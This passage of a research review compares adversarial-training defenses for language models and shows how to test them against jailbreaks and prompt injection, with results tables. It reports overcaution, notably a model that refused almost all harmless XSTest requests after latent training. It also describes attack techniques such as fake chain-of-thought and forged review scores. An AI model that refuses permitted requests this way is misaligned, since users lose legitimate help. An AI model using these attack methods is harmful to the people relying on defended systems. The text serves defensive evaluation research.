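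Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) changed the model's hidden states, the numbers its layers pass to one another. These states reflect the model's interpretation of a request more than its exact words, so one change to them may represent many ways of disguising a request.

Both methods regain several advantages of classifier training. They search afresh for each request, use a norm to limit the size of the change, and rely on a prepared refusal and a prepared harmful answer instead of a judge. However, the norm no longer corresponds to anything a person could see or write. Some changes within the limit may be worse than any real text could cause, and training against them could make the model too cautious. The training also does not cover any real attacks that move the hidden states farther than the limit allows.

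MixAT (Dékány and colleagues, 2025) tries to close this gap by first rewording the harmful request in ordinary language and then changing the numbers that represent the reworded text inside the model. To measure the worst case, the paper counts a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeds. Attacks broke fewer than 20% of requests with MixAT, compared with over 50% with earlier defenses.

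### Latent training compared with self-play

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with Sheshadri and colleagues' latent training on two models. They also tested circuit breakers (Zou and colleagues, 2024), which use no attacker and train the model to disrupt its own hidden states when they lead toward harmful output. All figures in the table are percentages, and those for Self-RedTeam come from a separate set of runs.

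| Model and training | ASR on WildJailbreak | ASR on DAN | Harmless requests styled as jailbreaks, answered | Harmless requests in XSTest, answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 67.5 | 54.0 | 98.4 | 92.4 | 24.7 |
| with Self-RedTeam | 19.2 | 21.3 | 90.8 | 94.8 | 22.0 |
| with latent training | 13.8 | 1.0 | 82.4 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| with circuit breakers | 31.2 | 5.0 | 89.2 | 93.6 | 25.7 |
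| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 86.4 | 39.0 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 35.0 |
| with Self-RedTeam | 48.4 | 21.7 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 35.8 |
| with latent training | 22.8 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 55.2 | 32.2 |
| with circuit breakers | 86.5 | 36.3 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 35.5 |

Latent training almost eliminated harmful answers to the DAN jailbreaks, but the Llama model then answered only one of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest (0.4%, down from 92.4%). It still gave harmful answers to 13.8% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak.

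The same Llama model answered 82.4% of the harmless requests styled as jailbreaks but only 0.4% of those in XSTest, and these results are hard to reconcile. XSTest uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and the model may have learned to refuse requests containing such words. The tests may also count useless answers differently, which would matter here because the low AlpacaEval score suggests that the model's answers had become worse overall. Self-RedTeam without private reasoning had the opposite problem on Llama, so a developer who ran only one of these tests would have missed one of the two failures.

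The comparison favors self-play for a model that has to remain useful, but it isn't neutral, because Liu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. They point out that both methods depend heavily on technical choices such as which layers to change. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported only small losses in ordinary use on other Llama models, so the collapse on XSTest may partly reflect unsuitable settings. On Qwen the damage was smaller, and latent training left less than half as many successful WildJailbreak attacks as Self-RedTeam did. Liu and colleagues also undervalue circuit breakers on Llama when they call the improvement modest, since circuit breakers stopped more of the DAN jailbreaks than Self-RedTeam did and had a better conversation score. On Qwen, circuit breakers did almost nothing.

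The over-refusal may come more from attacking hidden states in only one direction than from attacking them at all. The inner search looks for changes that make a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to refuse despite them. A second search could look for changes that make the model more likely to refuse a harmless request, and the model could learn to answer anyway. Self-RedTeam does this with text instead of hidden states, using disguised harmless seeds.

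## Testing a defense that was trained in a loop

During an attack-defense loop, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker and the defender, and both keep changing. A low ASR at the end of training can mean that the defender has become strong or that the attacker has become weak.

### Why the training curve is not a test

A GAN's loss is a poor measure of image quality for the same reason. A discriminator that has learned nothing may give every picture a probability of 1/2, just as the ideal one does at equilibrium. The loss is then the same in both cases, even if the generator produces pure noise. Judging the quality of the pictures requires examining them directly.

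The attack success rate can fall during the loop because the attacker has forgotten old strategies, narrowed to one trick or lost its learning signal, so a different attacker might still succeed.

The ASR can also rise while the defender improves. In CoER's loop, it rose from 29.3% in the first quarter of the adaptive attacks to 39.9% in the last quarter, counting only episodes in which the agent reached an injection. The defender's average reward fell from 0.30 to 0.19. But against the same frozen attacker, the defender was clearly more resistant after the loop than before. The most likely explanation is that the attacker had improved faster than the defender. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless used the training reward to choose which version of the defender to keep, which favors versions that happened to face weak attackers.

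Testing against a fixed set of attacks avoids the problem of an opponent that keeps changing, but it leaves out attackers who adapt to the defense. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many published defenses for image classifiers failed once attackers adapted to them. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a similar result for language model defenses.

### A test protocol

A more reliable test has seven parts:

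1. Freeze the defender, including its system prompt, tools and filters, before looking at any test results.
2. Replay attacks saved throughout training, to check whether the defender has forgotten any of them.
3. Bring in attackers that the defender never met, preferably built on other models.
4. Train a new attacker against the frozen defender.
5. Allow many attempts at each case, and report how the ASR grows with their number.
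6. Have people attack the defender.
7. Alongside all these tests, measure how well the defender does its ordinary task and how often it refuses harmless requests.

The main test in *AEGIS* covers only part of this, because the students' injections were fixed. The tests of CoER and GPT-5.6 go further.

### Replayed attacks

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against fake chain-of-thought, an attack in which the injected text imitates the defender's own reasoning. GPT-Red had discovered this technique during its training. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The improvement is large, but it is on a kind of attack OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI also says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish between them.

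Replay works best when the attacks were developed against the same defender. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) took 62 series of attacks that had each succeeded against one of three models and replayed each series three times against every model. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time against the original model, but only 11.8% of the time against the other two.

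A tester who tries each saved attack only once will miss some that still work. Resistance to attacks developed against other models is also weak evidence that a defender is robust, and it can depend on which model the attacks came from. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those developed against Gemini succeeded in 6 of 114 trials against GPT-5.4.

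### Attackers that the defender never met

Zhang and colleagues ran all of CoER's tests themselves, but some of the tests used attacks from outside the loop. The table gives the ASR, in percent, for the original agent, the agent after the loop, and the final agent, which had also learned from stronger models.

| Source of the attacks | Original | After the loop | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker from the loop | 41.3 | 25.8 | 0.2 |
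| One fixed template, 1,509 cases | 20.1 | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| InjecAgent, a public collection | 7.5 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| InjecAgent with an added command to override instructions | 22.7 | 17.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4, with up to one rewrite | 37.4 | 15.8 | 14.1 |

The last training stage stopped nearly all the attacks that the loop's own attacker could still land. It also worked well against InjecAgent, which Zhang and colleagues had kept out of training. But when GPT-5.4 was the attacker, it reduced successful attacks only from 150 to 134 out of 949. That test, from the AgentLAB benchmark, used both an unfamiliar attacker and attack goals that were absent from training, so it is unclear which made the training less effective. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker and defender started from the same model, and that a different kind of attacker could expose weaknesses theirs missed.

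For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues held out the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each area, such as web search, and every agentic coding task. GPT-5.6's robustness, the share of cases in which the defender succeeded, ended between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test. Wallace and colleagues note that mislabeled and ambiguous cases sometimes make 100% impossible, but they don't say how many such cases there are.

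These results look much worse than GPT-5.6's ASR of under 4% in the scenarios from the 2025 red-teaming competition, but the tests differ in important ways. Part of the held-out material consists of attacks selected because they had often worked, whereas GPT-Red had to find its own attacks in the competition scenarios. GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 before submitting them, which makes the low ASR more impressive. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the competition scenarios did not test it against a new attacker.

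Testing a defense against several unfamiliar attackers is better than testing it against one. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the best single attacker found 15 distinct successful inputs against Claude Opus 4.6, while three attackers together found 25. Some of this increase comes from extra attempts, since three attackers had three times the budget.

### A new attacker for the finished defender

An attacker trained only against the frozen defender can specialize in its weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and worse against others. Such specialization is a drawback in a general red-teaming model, but this test needs it because the goal is to find one defender's weaknesses.

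For CoER, Zhang and colleagues took an attacker saved during the loop and continued its training against the final defender. Its attack success rate on the test cases began at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% (seven successful attacks), and then fell to between 0.19% and 0.35%.

This is good evidence that the loop's attacker could not easily find a way around the defender. But the attacker succeeds in only 0.36% of episodes, or about one in 280, and all its other valid attacks earn the same small reward. It may have failed to improve because it had almost nothing to learn from. A stronger test would also train a different model as the attacker, after preparing it with examples of attacks that had worked against this defender. The 134 successful attacks by GPT-5.4 suggest that such examples exist.

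In the main text of their paper, Wallace and colleagues do not report training an attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a defender that stops 99% of attacks would probably fail at least once against an attacker who can try a hundred times. The number of attempts in a test should match the number a real attacker could make. Someone who plants an injection on a popular web page, for example, gets a new attempt with every agent that visits.

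Several measurements show that real attempts are not independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic later tested its own and competitors' models with up to 15 attempts, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results. Zhang and colleagues tested several defenders with eight attempts per case, two from each of four attackers saved during the loop.

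The table compares these measurements with the formula. All figures except the number of attempts are percentages.

| Defender | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 38.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 99.2 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 15 | 37.6 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| CoER comparison agent, trained without the loop | 15.0 | 8 | 72.8 | 23.0 |
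| CoER, final agent | 0.25 | 8 | 2.0 | 4.97 |

In most rows, the formula predicts too many successes because some cases are much harder than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the cases and never in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%, so the formula predicts success in 63% of cases after 100 attempts. The actual figure is 43%, because the attacker succeeds in about 87% of the vulnerable cases and none of the others. Similar attempts also make the prediction too high, since a second attack adds little if it repeats the idea of the first.

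CoER's final agent is the exception. The first attempt succeeded in only 3 of 1,187 cases, but eight attempts together succeeded in 59. The formula assumes a constant success rate, but these attempts came from different attackers, and some later ones evidently did better than the first. Reporting only the first result would have understated the agent's vulnerability to the loop's own attackers by a factor of about 20.

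Allowing more injections per task made little difference to the final agent. When Zhang and colleagues varied the limit from one injection per task to no limit, the final agent's attack success rate stayed between 0% and 0.17%, while the original agent's rose from 28.6% to 42.1%.

### Attackers that learn between attempts

Attempts also depend on each other when the attacker can see why earlier ones failed. *Adaptive Adversaries* measures this with 21 scenarios, such as assessing a vendor or drafting replies to support tickets. The attacker controls one part of the input, and a program checks the output for a specific violation. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers the defender's responses, while the defender starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

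When only the first round counted, the ASR was 0% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% for Gemini. Over 15 rounds, it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and it was still rising when the contests ended. A test with a single attempt would have rated two of these models as perfect. (In the ICML abstract, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues showed some attackers, but not others, their earlier attempts and the defender's replies. With 15 attempts each, the attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests and those without it won none, though the experiment covered only three scenarios. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect against CoER's original agent, where removing all feedback lowered the ASR from 38.8% to 29.6%. The ASR was still 36.0% when the attacker had a history from unrelated tasks, so much of the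 benefit in this test may not have come from information about the current case.

In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, the ASR fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender could also see the earlier rounds. Their main test applies to an attacker who can open a new session for every attempt, but it may overstate the risk for a system that remembers and recognizes repeated attacks.

Averages over many scenarios can hide serious weaknesses. In one scenario, the defender had to protect a previous user's password, and attacks succeeded against Claude in 30 of 60 contests but against Gemini in only 3. In another, the attacker slipped a forged review score into a reply to a paper's reviewers. Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 contests and Claude in none. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios for further testing because the first results differed so much, but the differences persisted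 in new contests.

A broader check, which searched the whole output for forbidden text, raised the number of successes from 108 to 152 of the 945 contests, but some of the additional cases only repeated text that the attacker had supplied. The defenders had no working tools, so a successful attack could make the model write something forbidden but could not make it carry out a harmful action.

### GPT-5.6 in a competitor's test

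OpenAI itself ran the tests reported in *GPT-Red*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that independent testing is still needed, and that the published percentages are not probabilities of a breach in real use.

Anthropic's test is independent of OpenAI, though Anthropic is a competitor. According to the news site TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involve coding, tools and graphical interfaces.

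Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, had an attack success rate of 3.1%, close to OpenAI's own figure of under 4%. Within 15 attempts, the rate rose to 20.0%, barely below the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The other GPT-5.6 versions, Terra and Luna, did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. In OpenAI's exercise, by contrast, each new model resisted GPT-Red better than the one before.

One possible explanation is that GPT-5.6 learned mainly to resist GPT-Red's kind of attack. Another is that GPT-5.5 had already gained much of the benefit from training on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The two tests' settings may also differ. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its own models are ahead, but less reason to favor one OpenAI model over another, so the near tie between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 is the most informative part of its results.

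### Human attackers and ordinary tasks

GPT-5.6 resisted every replayed human attack from the 2025 competition, but the participants had never seen the model and could not adjust their attacks to it. Live human testing matters because people may think of methods that no model has tried and because, as Jain and colleagues point out, language models may refuse to write some kinds of attack. OpenAI plans to continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red. Zhang and colleagues report no tests of CoER with human attackers.

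CoER's agent kept its ordinary abilities on average. In the fixed-template evaluation, the original and final agents both completed 80.9% of the 157 attack-free tasks. But the final agent completed fewer banking tasks (11 of 16, down from 15) and more shopping tasks (12 of 20, up from 7). These samples are small, but they suggest that the average may not show how the training affects a particular use.

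A defender can also perform worse under attack without becoming less secure, and the attack success rate alone doesn't show this. On travel tasks, the attack success rate was 2.9% both before and after CoER's last training stage, but the share of tasks that the agent completed safely fell from 82.1% to 67.1%.

Wallace and colleagues include over-refusal among the things they measure for GPT-5.6, but they give no results for it in the main text.
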